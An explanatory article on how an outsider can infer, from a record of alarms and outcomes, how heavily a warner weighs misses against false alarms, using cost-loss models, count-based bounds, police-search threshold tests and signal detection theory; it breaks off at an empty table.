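# Inferring how a warner weighs misses against false alarms from its record

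## Alarms, errors and the cost-loss ratio

Anyone who issues warnings makes two kinds of error. A false alarm is a warning that no event follows, and a miss is an event that no warning preceded. Better evidence can reduce both, but with the same evidence, a warner can reduce one only by increasing the other. If it warns on weaker signs, it will miss fewer events but raise more false alarms. How strong the signs must be before it warns depends on how bad it thinks each error is. Weather services face this choice with tornadoes, as do doctors when they treat before a diagnosis is certain and researchers when they publicly warn of a catastrophe from AI. A warner need never state how much worse it thinks a miss is than a false alarm, and may not know. The question is how far an outsider can infer this from the warner's past alarms and what followed them.

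A "warner" here means any person, agency, company or automated system that decides, case by case, whether to raise an alarm. A decision opportunity is any occasion when the warner could have raised an alarm, even if it did not. For example, a forecaster who studies a storm and issues no warning has had a decision opportunity.

### Counting alarms and events

At each decision opportunity, the warner either raises an alarm or stays silent, and the event either happens or does not. An analyst can therefore sort the whole record into a two-by-two table. In the invented example below, a warner had 1,000 decision opportunities, raised 100 alarms and faced 50 events, 40 of which came after an alarm.

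| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 hits | 60 false alarms | 100 |
| Silence | 10 misses | 890 correct silences | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Six rates follow from these counts.

| Rate | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (f) | Share of all decision opportunities on which the event happens | 50/1,000 = 5% |
| Hit rate | Share of events that an alarm preceded | 40/50 = 80% |
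| False-alarm rate | Share of non-events for which the warner raised an alarm | 60/950 = 6.3% |
| False-alarm ratio | Share of alarms that no event followed | 60/100 = 60% |
| Success ratio | Share of alarms that an event followed | 40/100 = 40% |
| Event rate after silence | Share of silences on which the event happened anyway | 10/900 = 1.1% |

The false-alarm rate and the false-alarm ratio are easy to confuse, but here they differ almost tenfold. The rate divides the 60 false alarms by the 950 occasions on which nothing happened, while the ratio divides them by the 100 warnings. When events are rare, the rate is usually far smaller than the ratio, so a warner can have a low false-alarm rate and still be wrong most times it warns.

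Specialists also confuse the false-alarm ratio with the false-alarm rate. Barnes and colleagues, in *False alarms and close calls* (2007), gave the "false alarm rate" of US tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76, but this figure was the ratio, meaning that a tornado followed only about one warning in four. They corrected the term in a 2009 corrigendum, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?*, which also surveyed American Meteorological Society journals from 2001 to 2007 and found that 10 of the 26 articles using these terms did so inconsistently with the accepted definitions. Anyone who takes a figure from this literature has to check what the author divided by. An outsider can compute the ratio from the alarms alone, but the rate also requires a count of the correct silences, which many warners never log.

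### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists have long used the cost-loss model to decide how sure a warner should be before it raises an alarm. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the model back to work by Anders Ångström in 1922. In the model, a decision-maker can protect against an event, such as ice on a road, by paying a cost C whether or not the event happens. Without protection, the decision-maker loses L if the event happens and nothing if it does not.

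Suppose the probability of the event is p. Protecting costs C for certain. Going without costs L with probability p, which over many such occasions averages pL. Protection is the cheaper course when pL is greater than C, or in other words when

p > C/L.

The fraction C/L is the cost-loss ratio. For someone who wants the lowest average expense, it is also the alarm threshold t, the probability above which to act.

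Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the model to Aesop's shepherd boy. They suppose that each cry brings six villagers running for an hour, at $10 an hour each, so C is $60. A wolf that meets no resistance takes three sheep at $200 each, so L is $600. The ratio is 0.1, and the boy ought to cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Roulston and Smith point out that this sensible policy could produce a false-alarm ratio as high as 90%. (They call it a "false alarm rate", and say in a footnote that they mean the ratio.)

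At those prices, the villagers in the invented record above spend $6,000 turning out 100 times and lose another $6,000 in sheep to the 10 wolves the boy missed, for a total of $12,000. If they never responded, the 50 wolves would cost them $30,000, and guarding the flock on all 1,000 occasions would cost $60,000. A perfect warner would call them out 50 times, for $3,000. The boy is therefore well worth listening to, since his warnings bring two thirds of the saving that perfect warnings would. But if the villagers' time were worth $50 an hour, C would be $300 and the same record would cost $36,000, so they would do better to ignore him and lose $30,000. Richardson uses rainfall forecasts to make the general point that the same set of forecasts can be valuable to one user and worthless to another, because their cost-loss ratios differ.

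### Why only one number matters

The simple model has some unrealistic features. Protection works perfectly, and a false alarm costs exactly as much as a hit. Both restrictions can go. Let the four outcomes have any costs at all: a for a hit, b for a false alarm, m for a miss and s for a correct silence. At probability p,

- raising the alarm costs pa + (1 − p)b on average;
- staying silent costs pm + (1 − p)s on average.

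The alarm is cheaper when

p(m − a) > (1 − p)(b − s).

Each bracket is the price of one error. The first, m − a, is how much worse it is to miss an event than to have warned of it. The second, b − s, is how much worse it is to warn of nothing than to have stayed quiet. (Both have to be positive, or the warner would have no dilemma.) Divide one by the other and call the result the miss weight, K:

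K = (m − a)/(b − s).

K is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. The condition for an alarm becomes p/(1 − p) > 1/K, so the threshold is

t = 1/(1 + K), and conversely K = (1 − t)/t.

The decision depends on the four costs only through a single ratio, K. In the simple model a and b are both C, m is L and s is zero, which gives K = (L − C)/C. For the wolf prices, K is 540/60, or 9. It is 9 rather than 10, even though an unprotected attack costs ten times as much as a call-out, because the villagers would have spent $60 on the call-out if the boy had warned them of that wolf. The miss therefore cost them only an extra $540.

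Other fields, including medicine, use the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the medical version, devised by Pauker and Kassirer. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. The ratio B/H is the miss weight.

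Richardson collects several cost-loss ratios that researchers have estimated for real decisions. The table converts them, along with the wolf example, into miss weights.

| Decision | C/L, equal to t | Miss weight K |
|---|---|---|
| Loading extra fuel on aircraft | 0.01 to 0.12 | 99 to 7 |
| Protecting orchards | 0.02 to 0.05 | 49 to 19 |
| Protecting drying raisins | 0.03 | 32 |
| Answering the shepherd boy | 0.10 | 9 |
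| Gritting roads in winter | 0.125 | 7 |
| Any decision with equally bad errors | 0.50 | 1 |

At low thresholds, small differences in the threshold correspond to large differences in the miss weight, K. A warner who acts at 2% has a K of 49 and one who acts at 1% has a K of 99, but telling them apart from their records would take a great deal of data.

K also doesn't determine the four costs themselves. The warner's threshold stays the same if all four costs double, or if the same amount is added to the costs of both outcomes in which the event happens, such as damage that no warning could prevent. We therefore cannot infer from a record of alarms how bad the warner thinks the event is. At most, we can infer how much the warner thinks an alarm would help, relative to the cost of a false one.

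That makes K a mixture of values and beliefs about the world. If the villagers always arrive late and save only half the sheep the wolf would have taken, a hit costs $60 for the call-out plus $300 in lost sheep, while a miss still costs $600. The miss weight falls from 9 to 4 and the threshold rises from 10% to 20%, even though the villagers value their sheep as much as before. A warner that keeps quiet until it is fairly sure may therefore be indifferent to disaster, or it may doubt that its warnings do much good.

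### From the record back to the costs

The reasoning so far starts with costs and derives a threshold. A fruit grower estimates the cost of frost protection and of a lost crop, then works out when to act. An outsider with a warner's record has to work backwards, first estimating the threshold from the pattern of alarms and events and then converting it into a miss weight.

The reversal makes sense because a yes-or-no warning always has a threshold behind it. Roulston and Smith argue that a forecaster who issues such warnings instead of probabilities is making implicit assumptions about the recipients' cost-loss ratios. In *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (2018), Brooks and Correia tried to recover such assumptions from 31 years of US warnings. They call their approach archaeological and aim to find out what the "culture" of the weather service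 "implicitly values". They looked for shifts in the threshold over time but did not try to estimate K. They also write that they know of no work estimating what the two kinds of error cost, so there was no independent figure to check an estimate of K against.

It is hard to infer t from the record because t is a probability in the warner's mind and the record contains only counts. The 100 alarms in the invented example may include some that the warner raised when 95% sure and others raised with great hesitation, and the table does not separate them. The next two sections cover how much the counts reveal anyway and what a model such as signal detection theory can add. Every method needs three assumptions in some form.

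1. **The warner minimises expected cost.** It raises an alarm whenever its probability for the event exceeds t, stays silent otherwise, and keeps the same t throughout the record.
2. **Its beliefs are accurate.** Among the cases to which it gives a 10% chance, the event happens about 10% of the time.
3. **The costs are its own.** The K behind its decisions expresses how bad the warner itself thinks the two errors are.

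Richardson shows that the same threshold formula holds when the decision-maker maximises expected utility, a measure of how much it prefers one outcome to another, rather than minimising expected monetary cost. A warner who dreads a large loss more than its average cost would justify therefore has a lower threshold and a higher K. The formula fits less well when people don't maximise expected utility. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that the thresholds the medical model recommends have typically looked implausibly far from those doctors use in practice, and one possible reason they give is that people often violate expected utility theory.

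A warner can also rationally aim for something other than the lowest average loss. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, simulates months of 30 daily forecasts for a hazard that strikes one day in 30 on average, with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. A false-alarm rate of 0.08 gives the lowest average loss, but a rate of 0.23 is best for limiting losses in an unusually bad month. An outsider who mistook the second policy for an attempt to minimise average loss would, using Stephenson's equations, infer a miss weight of about 27 instead of the true value of 9.

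The inference requires accurate beliefs because a warner acts on the probability it believes. Roulston and Smith note that the shepherd boy would behave the same way whether or not his estimate was reliable, as long as he thought it was. Suppose a boy with a threshold of 10% doubles every probability. He cries wolf once the real chance reaches 5%, so his record looks like that of an accurate boy with a K of 19. Exaggerated fear and a strong aversion to misses can therefore produce the same counts, a problem that needs its own section.

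Meteorologists built the cost-loss model for a decision-maker who both pays for the protection and suffers the loss. Warners are seldom in that position. The villagers bear the $60 and the $600, while the boy might be scolded for a false alarm and lose his job over a missed wolf. He may be applying the villagers' costs or his own, or he may be holding back some alarms because he expects people to stop listening. An outsider who computes K from his cries gets a single number in each case, and needs other evidence to tell which case produced it.

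## What the counts alone establish

If all three assumptions hold (the warner minimises expected cost, its beliefs are accurate and the costs are its own), its threshold t must lie between two rates from the two-by-two table, the event rate after silence and the success ratio. In the invented record, these are 1.1% and 40%.

### Proof of the limits

The proof takes four steps and uses nothing beyond averages.

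1. The warner raises an alarm only when it thinks the probability of the event is above t. Each of the 100 alarms therefore came with a probability above t, so the average of those 100 probabilities is above t too.
2. Because the warner's beliefs are accurate, its average probability over the alarms matches the share of them that an event follows. If it gave 60 of the alarms a 20% chance and the other 40 a 70% chance, for example, 12 + 28 = 40 events would follow.
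3. That share is the success ratio, so the success ratio is above t.
4. The warner stays silent only when its probability is t or less. Its average probability over the 900 silences is therefore at most t, and that average matches the event rate after silence.

Putting these together,

event rate after silence ≤ t < success ratio.

(The averages match exactly only in the long run. With few events, chance can move both limits a long way.)

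Since K = (1 − t)/t falls as t rises, the limits change places when we convert them into miss weights. In terms of the counts,

false alarms/hits < K ≤ correct silences/misses.

In the invented record, 60 alarms were false and 40 were followed by events, while 890 silences were correct and 10 were misses. The ratios 60/40 and 890/10 put K, the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm, between 1.5 and 89. That range is wide, but it shows that this warner doesn't weigh a false alarm more heavily than a miss. If events had followed more than half of its alarms, the counts would not have established even that.

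The lower limit on K comes entirely from the alarms, so an outsider can often work it out from public warnings. The upper limit also requires a count of correct silences, which depends on what the analyst counts as a decision opportunity. Suppose the sheep were locked in a barn on 700 of the 1,000 occasions, when nobody could have expected a wolf to reach them. Excluding those occasions leaves 190 correct silences and 10 misses, so K is at most 19. If the analyst instead keeps those occasions and adds 9,000 more nights in the barn, the limit rises to 989.

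Brooks raises this problem for tornadoes in *The Relationship Between ROC, Performance, and the Quality-Decision Threshold Diagrams*, asking whether the forecaster's task is to tell a tornado from no storm at all or from a severe storm that produces no tornado. An analyst may leave out easy cases if the warner could have recognised them at the time, because the proof works for any group of cases that the warner could have picked out. But leaving out silences because they later proved harmless would inflate the event rate after silence and make the upper limit on K look tighter than it is.

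### Who should heed the warnings

The same limits answer a question about users. Someone who can pay C for protection against a loss L could heed the warnings, never protect or always protect. Over the invented record, these policies cost:

- heeding the warnings: 100C + 10L
- never protecting: 50L
- always protecting: 1,000C

Heeding the warnings beats never protecting when 100C is less than 40L, so the cost-loss ratio must be below 0.40. It beats always protecting when 10L is less than 900C, so the ratio must be above 0.011. These limits are again the success ratio and the event rate after silence, and Brooks gives the same range for users who find value in a set of forecasts. The villagers who valued their time at $10 an hour had a ratio of 0.1, well inside the range. At $50 an hour their ratio was 0.5, above the range, so they did better to ignore the boy.

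The two ranges agree because a warner that minimises its own expected cost must do at least as well, by its own weighting of misses against false alarms, as if it had always raised the alarm or never raised it. We can therefore infer from the counts that the warnings are worth heeding under the warner's own weighting, which holds for every K between 1.5 and 89.

### The economists' version

Economists arrived at this condition from the more general question of whether a person's many choices could be the best available, given perceptions that nobody else can see. Caplin and Martin (2015), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, showed that the answer depends on whether the person could have gained by replacing one action with another every time they chose it. They call the condition "No Improving Action Switches".

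Suppose a warner counts one miss as K false alarms. If it had stayed silent on all 100 occasions when it raised an alarm, it would have avoided 60 false alarms but turned 40 hits into misses, which is no improvement as long as 40K is at least 60. If it had raised an alarm on all 900 occasions when it stayed silent, it would have prevented 10 misses but added 890 false alarms, which is no improvement as long as 10K is at most 890. For neither change to be an improvement, K must lie between 1.5 and 89.

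The theorem also works in the other direction. For any K that passes both tests, some pattern of private evidence would have led a rational warner to produce exactly this record. Caplin and Martin (2011), in the working-paper version, prove this by giving the decision-maker a single belief for each action. Here, the warner would believe the chance of the event was 40% every time it raised an alarm and 1.1% every time it stayed silent, so it would behave identically with a threshold of 2%, 10% or 39%. Narrowing the range therefore requires data beyond the four counts or further assumptions.

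If events followed a larger share of silences than of alarms, no positive K would fit, and at least one assumption would have to be wrong.

We can check the range against an experiment where we know the true threshold. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses data from Dean and Neligh, who showed people 100 red and blue balls and asked whether 49 or 51 were red. Both counts were equally likely, and a correct guess earned the same prize either way, so the two errors were equally bad. K should therefore be 1 and the threshold 50%.

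Treat a guess of "49" as the alarm. When the prize was a 5% chance of a fixed sum of money, 65% of those guesses were right, while 30% of the guesses of "51" were wrong. The range of 30% to 65% contains the true threshold, as it should. When the prize was a 95% chance of the money, people guessed more accurately, and the range widened to between 23% and 74%. (These figures pool all the participants.)

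The better a warner's evidence, the less its counts reveal about its threshold. A perfect warner has a success ratio of 100% and an event rate after silence of zero, which would fit any threshold. If alarms came at random, both rates would equal the base rate, and only a threshold equal to the base rate would fit. The counts therefore place the weakest limits on the thresholds of skilled forecasting services, whose values people may most want to know.

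### The average alarm and the weakest one

A warner's threshold is the lowest probability at which it raises an alarm. Its success ratio, the share of its alarms that prove correct, is the average probability over all the alarms, most of which may have had far stronger evidence behind them than the threshold requires. The most common mistake in this area is to treat the success ratio as the threshold. If 60% of a warner's alarms are false, for example, a reader making this mistake would conclude that the warner acts once it is 40% sure, and so treats a miss as 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

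The four invented warners below illustrate the difference. Besides the alarms in the table, each warner has many silences, on which the chance of the event was about 1%.

| Warner | Threshold | Its alarms | Success ratio | True K | K if the success ratio were the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50 at a probability of 80% | 80% | 9 | 0.25 |
| B | 10% | 200 at 20% | 20% | 9 | 4 |
| C | 5% | 50 at 10% and 50 at 70% | 40% | 19 | 1.5 |
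| D | 30% | 100 at 40% | 40% | 2.3 | 1.5 |

Suppose warners A and B weigh misses against false alarms the same way. A has better evidence, because the cases it sees are either nearly safe or very dangerous, while B has only vague signs. This difference alone makes A seem much more reluctant to raise a false alarm.

C and D have different values but the same success ratio. C raises an alarm when the chance of an event is 10%, and D would not. If each also stayed silent 900 times and missed 10 events, both would produce exactly the invented record, so an outsider with only the table could not tell them apart.

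The mistake always makes K look too small, because the weakest alarm cannot have better evidence than the average one. The size of the error depends on how the warner's probabilities are spread above the threshold, and the counts contain no information about that. Mensch and Malik (2024), in *Posterior-Mean Separable Costs of Information Acquisition*, describe the same obstacle in data on economic choices. Different spreads of belief can produce identical choices, so an analyst who wants a single belief for each action has to average all the beliefs that led to it.

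### The same problem in police searches

Researchers ran into this problem, with much more at stake, when they tested police searches for racial bias. An officer who stops a car decides whether to search it, and the search either finds contraband or doesn't. If officers search black drivers on weaker evidence than white drivers, their threshold for black drivers is lower. The economist Gary Becker had proposed a way to detect such double standards, now called the outcome test, which compares the success ratios of decisions about different groups. If searches of black drivers find contraband less often, the test concludes that officers are searching them on weaker evidence. (This literature calls the success ratio of searches the "hit rate".)

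*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) explains how the outcome test can go wrong. Suppose that white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, that black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and that officers can tell which is which. Officers who search everyone whose chance is above 10% will find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of black drivers. The outcome test would indicate bias against black drivers, even though the threshold is the same for everyone. This problem is called "infra-marginality" because the success ratio includes all the cases beyond the margin, while the threshold concerns only the case at the margin.

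They also constructed two hypothetical situations with identical statistics. In both, officers search 71% of red drivers and find contraband in 39% of those searches, while for blue drivers the figures are 64% and 44%. In the first situation, the thresholds are 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, so red drivers face discrimination. In the second, they are 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, so blue drivers do.

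There is one argument for equating the two quantities. Simoiu and colleagues describe an economic model by Knowles and others in which drivers weigh the benefits of carrying contraband against the risk that police will catch them. In the model, drivers who are searched more often respond by carrying less, until every search is equally likely to succeed and the average search has the same chance of success as a marginal one. Critics replied that drivers would need perfect knowledge of their chances of being searched. The argument does not extend to tornado warnings, because tornadoes do not respond to forecasters.

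Simoiu and colleagues analysed 4.5 million traffic stops made from 2009 to 2014 by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. They had no record of contraband in cars that officers did not search, so they could not calculate an event rate after silence or set a lower limit on the threshold. They instead built a model in which an officer estimates the probability p that the driver is carrying contraband and searches if p reaches a threshold. In the model, the probabilities for each racial group in each department follow a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and is defined by its mean and spread.

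That leaves three unknowns for each group in each department (the mean, the spread and the threshold) but only two observed rates. Simoiu and colleagues reduced the number of unknowns by assuming that the mean and the spread each combine one effect for the driver's race with another for the department. With four groups and 100 departments, the number falls from 1,200 to 606, fewer than the 800 observed rates. They also used a hierarchical statistical model, which draws on data from the other departments when estimating values for those with few stops.

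| Drivers | Share of stops with a search | Success ratio of searches | Inferred threshold (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14–16%) |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3–10%) |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5–8%) |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11–16%) |

The success ratios for white and black drivers are close, but the inferred threshold for white drivers is about twice as high. Searches of Asian drivers succeed less often than searches of black drivers, yet Asian drivers face the higher threshold. The thresholds imply miss weights of about 6 for white drivers and 13 for black drivers, meaning that officers behaved as if overlooking contraband were that many times as bad as a fruitless search. Computing the weights from the success ratios instead would have given 2.1 and 2.4. The higher miss weight for black drivers need not mean that officers cared more about finding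 contraband on them. Officers may have cared less about searching an innocent black driver, since only the ratio of the two concerns affects their decisions.

In Raleigh, the outcome test and the model pointed in opposite directions. Searches found contraband on 16% of the black drivers searched and 13% of the white drivers, which would suggest bias against white drivers. The model put the search threshold at 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which would suggest bias against black drivers. Simoiu and colleagues suggest that the results differed because officers more often saw contraband in plain view when they stopped black drivers. Stops of black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a plain-view search, and such searches succeeded 52% of the time. A few searches that are almost certain to succeed can raise the average success rate without any change in the threshold.

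Simoiu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know for sure which test better describes decisions in Raleigh, but they found that the gap between groups' inferred thresholds persisted when they simulated officers whose thresholds varied from stop to stop. Their model also closely reproduces the observed search rates and success ratios. This fit is only limited support for the inferred thresholds, since the example of the red and blue drivers showed that very different thresholds can produce the same rates. The estimates also depend on assuming a particular shape for officers' beliefs and separate effects for race and department. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017), by some of the same researchers, reports that the test had already been used to analyse tens of millions of stops across the United States.

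### Inverse decision theory

A single yes-or-no alarm has one unknown, K, but the same reasoning extends to the many real procedures that involve several decisions and several kinds of loss. Swartz, Cox and colleagues developed this extension for medicine in *Inverse decision theory* (2006). To find the best treatment rule, a doctor needs to know how common the disease is, how reliable the tests are and how bad each outcome would be. Data can supply the first two, but the losses are much harder to specify because they mix money with patients' health. Swartz and colleagues therefore start from a widely accepted rule and find every set of losses for which that rule would be optimal.

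The procedure is a longer version of the test for wholesale switches. The analyst lists the alternative rules and writes each one's expected loss as a sum of the unknown losses weighted by known probabilities. The accepted rule must do at least as well as every alternative, so each comparison gives one linear inequality. The losses that satisfy all the inequalities form a region. For the invented warner, the alternatives of always and never raising the alarm give two inequalities, and the region is the range of K from 1.5 to 89.

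They applied the method to screening for precancerous lesions of the cervix. The standard of care begins with a Pap smear. A positive result leads to a colposcopy, in which a doctor examines the cervix under magnification. A positive colposcopy leads to a biopsy, and a positive biopsy leads to treatment. They took the accuracy of the tests from published research and a sample of 624 women, assumed that the standard of care was optimal, and worked backwards to the losses. An earlier conference abstract, *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio* (Swartz, Cox and colleagues, 2004), gives figures for part of the region.

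Skipping the biopsy and treating every woman with a positive colposcopy was better whenever the net loss from treating a healthy woman was less than 1.4 times the added burden of a biopsy, counting both money and effects on patients. Anyone who thinks the standard sequence is best must therefore put that loss at 1.4 times the burden or more. Swartz and colleagues also found that the cost-benefit ratio was at least 0.0862. If this is the ratio usual in medicine, the net harm of treating a healthy patient divided by the net benefit of treating a sick one, it equals 1/K, so the miss weight K is at most about 11.6 and the threshold for treatment is at least about 8%.

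The 2006 article, which also allows for uncertainty about the accuracy of the tests, reports evidence in favour of the standard of care. That is a different kind of conclusion from the bound on the cost-benefit ratio. An analyst who assumes that a rule is optimal can learn about the losses, and one who already has some idea of the losses can check whether the rule is optimal, but the same data cannot do both jobs without circularity. Nor does the region have to describe anyone's actual values. A standard of care can persist out of habit, and the method would still find losses that justify it, provided that any exist. (Computer scientists have since extended inverse decision theory to records that show the evidence behind each decision.)

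Watching the same person make a different decision can shrink the region. In *Revealed Bayesian Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) give an example in which a person can bet on either of two equally likely states or take a medium prize for certain. The bet yields a prize worth 1 if it is right and a prize worth 0 if it is wrong. When the person took the medium prize, the better bet would have won 60% of the time, so the medium prize must be worth at least 0.6. When the person bet on the second state, the bet won 80% of the time, so the medium prize can be worth at most 0.8.

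The person also faces the same choice without the medium prize. How much this second decision narrows the range for the medium prize's value depends on what the analyst assumes about the person's information. If the person could choose what to learn, at a cost unknown to the analyst, the range stays at 0.6 to 0.8. If both decisions allowed the same choice of things to learn, with no difference in cost, the range narrows to 0.7 to 0.8. If the person had exactly the same information both times, whatever the prizes, the medium prize must be worth exactly 0.8.

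## A single estimate from signal detection theory

Any K between 1.5 and 89 fits the invented record because the counts don't show how strong the warner's evidence was on each occasion. An analyst who assumes a particular distribution for the strength of that evidence can estimate a single value of K. The usual assumption comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements such as whether a faint tone is present in noise.

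Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, introduce signal detection theory with the example of someone deciding whether a scowling face is angry. Angry people tend to scowl more, but people also scowl when they concentrate. An observer who often sees anger where there is none may be bad at telling the two kinds of scowl apart, or may prefer to err on the side of "angry". The theory measures the ability to tell them apart as sensitivity, and the preference for one answer as bias. How a warner weighs misses against false alarms affects only its bias.

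### Two bell curves

Suppose one number sums up everything the warner knows on a given occasion, with higher values meaning stronger evidence for the event. For the shepherd boy, the number might combine rustling bushes, paw prints and nervous sheep. It varies from night to night, and is higher on some nights without a wolf than on some nights with one.

The standard assumption is that the evidence follows one normal distribution, or bell curve, on occasions without an event and another on occasions with one. In the simplest version, both curves have the same spread. If we scale the evidence so that the non-event curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the mean of the event curve is the sensitivity, d′. When d′ is 0, the evidence is useless, and as d′ increases, the curves overlap less.

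The warner raises an alarm whenever the evidence exceeds some cut-off. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of the non-event curve above the cut-off, and the hit rate, H, is the share of the event curve above it. To recover the cut-off from these shares, let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of its area to the left, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. The cut-off then lies at −z(F), which is also z(H) below the mean of the event curve. The distance between the two means is therefore

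d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The likelihood ratio at the threshold, β, is the height of the event curve at the cut-off divided by the height of the non-event curve there. It measures how much more probable the borderline evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not. A standard bell curve's height at a distance z from its mean is proportional to exp(−z²/2), so

ln β = (z(F)² − z(H)²)/2.

### From β to the miss weight

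Bayes' rule connects β to the warner's values. Before seeing any evidence, the warner faces odds of f/(1 − f) that the event will happen. The evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio. A warner that minimises expected cost raises an alarm when the resulting odds exceed 1/K, so at the cut-off

β × f/(1 − f) = 1/K.

Rearranging gives

β = ((1 − f)/f)/K and K = (1 − f)/(fβ).

With a base rate of 5%, a warner that thought misses and false alarms equally bad would warn only when the evidence was at least 19 times as probable under the event as under its absence. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2019) derive the formula for converting a likelihood-ratio cut-off β and a base rate f into a probability threshold, t = βf/(1 − f + βf). They also explain that a cut-off on the likelihood ratio is the right kind of rule because, by the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other rule with the same false-alarm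 rate has a higher hit rate.

β also has a geometric meaning. Suppose we plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off. The result is a curve known as the relative (or receiver) operating characteristic, or ROC, and the warner's own pair of rates is its operating point. If the warner lowers its cut-off very slightly, the hit rate rises in proportion to the height of the event curve at that point, and the false-alarm rate rises in proportion to the height of the non-event curve. The slope of the ROC at the operating point is the ratio of these heights, which is β.

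### The invented record, step by step

The invented warner had a base rate of 0.05, a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.063.

1. z(H) is 0.84 and z(F) is −1.53.
2. d′ = 0.84 + 1.53, or about 2.4.
3. ln β = (2.34 − 0.71)/2 = 0.81, so β is about 2.3.
4. K = 0.95/(0.05 × 2.26), or about 8.4.
5. t = 1/(1 + 8.4), or about 0.11.

The 8.4 comes from the slope. If the warner relaxed its cut-off enough to add one percentage point to its false-alarm rate, it would raise 9.5 more false alarms. Its hit rate would rise by about 2.26 points, which is 1.13 more hits. Each extra hit would therefore come with about 8.4 false alarms, compared with only 1.5 per hit in the existing record. We infer that the warner didn't relax its cut-off further because it thought more hits weren't worth that many false alarms. This inference uses the bell curves to estimate how good the next-weakest alarm would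 have been, which can't be estimated from the counts alone.

The estimate still depends on what the analyst counts as a decision opportunity. The table applies the formulas to three versions of the invented record: one without the 700 nights when the sheep were safely in the barn, the original, and one with 9,000 more barn nights.

| Occasions counted | Base rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Limits on K from the counts | Estimated K |
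|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 16.7% | 24% | 1.5 | 1.5 to 19 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 6.3% | 2.4 | 1.5 to 89 | 8.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 3.4 | 1.5 to 989 | 12.1 |

The estimate of K changes far less than the upper limit, but it still more than doubles, even though the boy behaves identically in all three rows. As Brooks notes, counting fewer easy cases raises the apparent base rate and lowers the apparent d′. At most one of the three estimates can be right, because the evidence can't follow the same simple model under every way of counting. Adding thousands of nights with almost no sign of a wolf changes the shape of the non-event curve.

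### Curves with different spreads

Brooks and Correia say that they gave the two curves equal standard deviations "for ease", and there is often no better reason to do so. The evidence might vary more on nights with a wolf than on nights without one, because some wolves howl as they approach and others make no sound. It might instead vary less, if wolves attack only under particular conditions that the boy can recognise.

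If the event curve has s times the spread of the non-event curve, its height at the cut-off is divided by s, because stretching a bell curve also flattens it. This divides β by s too. Since K is inversely proportional to β, the estimate for the invented record becomes about 8.4s.

| Spread of the event curve (s) | Estimated K | Threshold t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 19% |
| 1 | 8.4 | 11% |
| 1.5 | 12.6 | 7% |

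All three versions fit the record exactly. (With unequal spreads, a single cut-off is no longer exactly the best rule. When s is 0.5, extremely strong evidence would favour silence again, but only about one non-event in 8,000 would produce it.)

One operating point can't determine s, the spread of the event curve. The false-alarm rate fixes the cut-off at 1.53, but any value of s fits the hit rate if the curve's mean is 1.53 + 0.84s. The analyst therefore has to choose s first to get a single K.

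A second operating point would help, if the warner had the same quality of evidence but used a different cut-off. If the model is right, plotting z(H) against z(F) for several cut-offs gives a straight line with a slope of 1/s. Suppose the villagers complain, and the boy becomes cautious enough to cut his false-alarm rate to 2%. His hit rate should fall from 80% to 62% if the spreads are equal (s = 1), to 42% if s is 0.5, and to 69% if s is 1.5. Over another 50 wolves, he would get about 31, 21 and 34 hits respectively. The analyst might rule out s = 0.5 with that much data, but 31 and 34 hits are too close to tell apart. Asking the warner how confident it was each time would provide several operating points at once, since each level of confidence can serve as a cut-off.

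Differences between people create another difficulty when the warner is an agency with many staff. Feng and colleagues show that if several decision-makers operate at different points on the same ROC curve, the average of those points falls below the curve, because it bends downwards. They apply this to comparisons between doctors and algorithms, using data on more than a million pregnancy check-ups in China. Doctors whose average falls below an algorithm's curve may have used the evidence just as well as the algorithm and differed from one another only in how they weighed the errors.

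Averaging distorts the miss weight too. Two forecasters might each have a d′ of 2.5 and a base rate of 5%, with a K of 3 for one and 30 for the other. If an analyst pools equal numbers of their decisions, the formulas give a d′ of about 2.3 and a K of about 11.

### Brooks's diagram of quality and threshold

Brooks uses these formulas to convert each operating point into a measure of forecast quality, z(H) − z(F), and an implied cost ratio, α, which is the same quantity as the alarm threshold t.

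Brooks finds α by moving along the ROC for a given d′ and matching each point to the user for whom it would be best. If the spreads are equal, the best point for a user whose α equals the base rate is where the slope is 1 and the share of events missed equals the share of non-events that draw false alarms. He calls the plot of α against quality a quality-decision threshold diagram. It is meant to show whether a record changed because the forecasts improved or because the forecasters changed how readily they warned.

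The table below shows the boy's original record, then two possible later ones. In one he has become more cautious, and in the other he has got a dog that is good at smelling wolves.

| Record | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Quality (d′) | Implied threshold (α) | Implied K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
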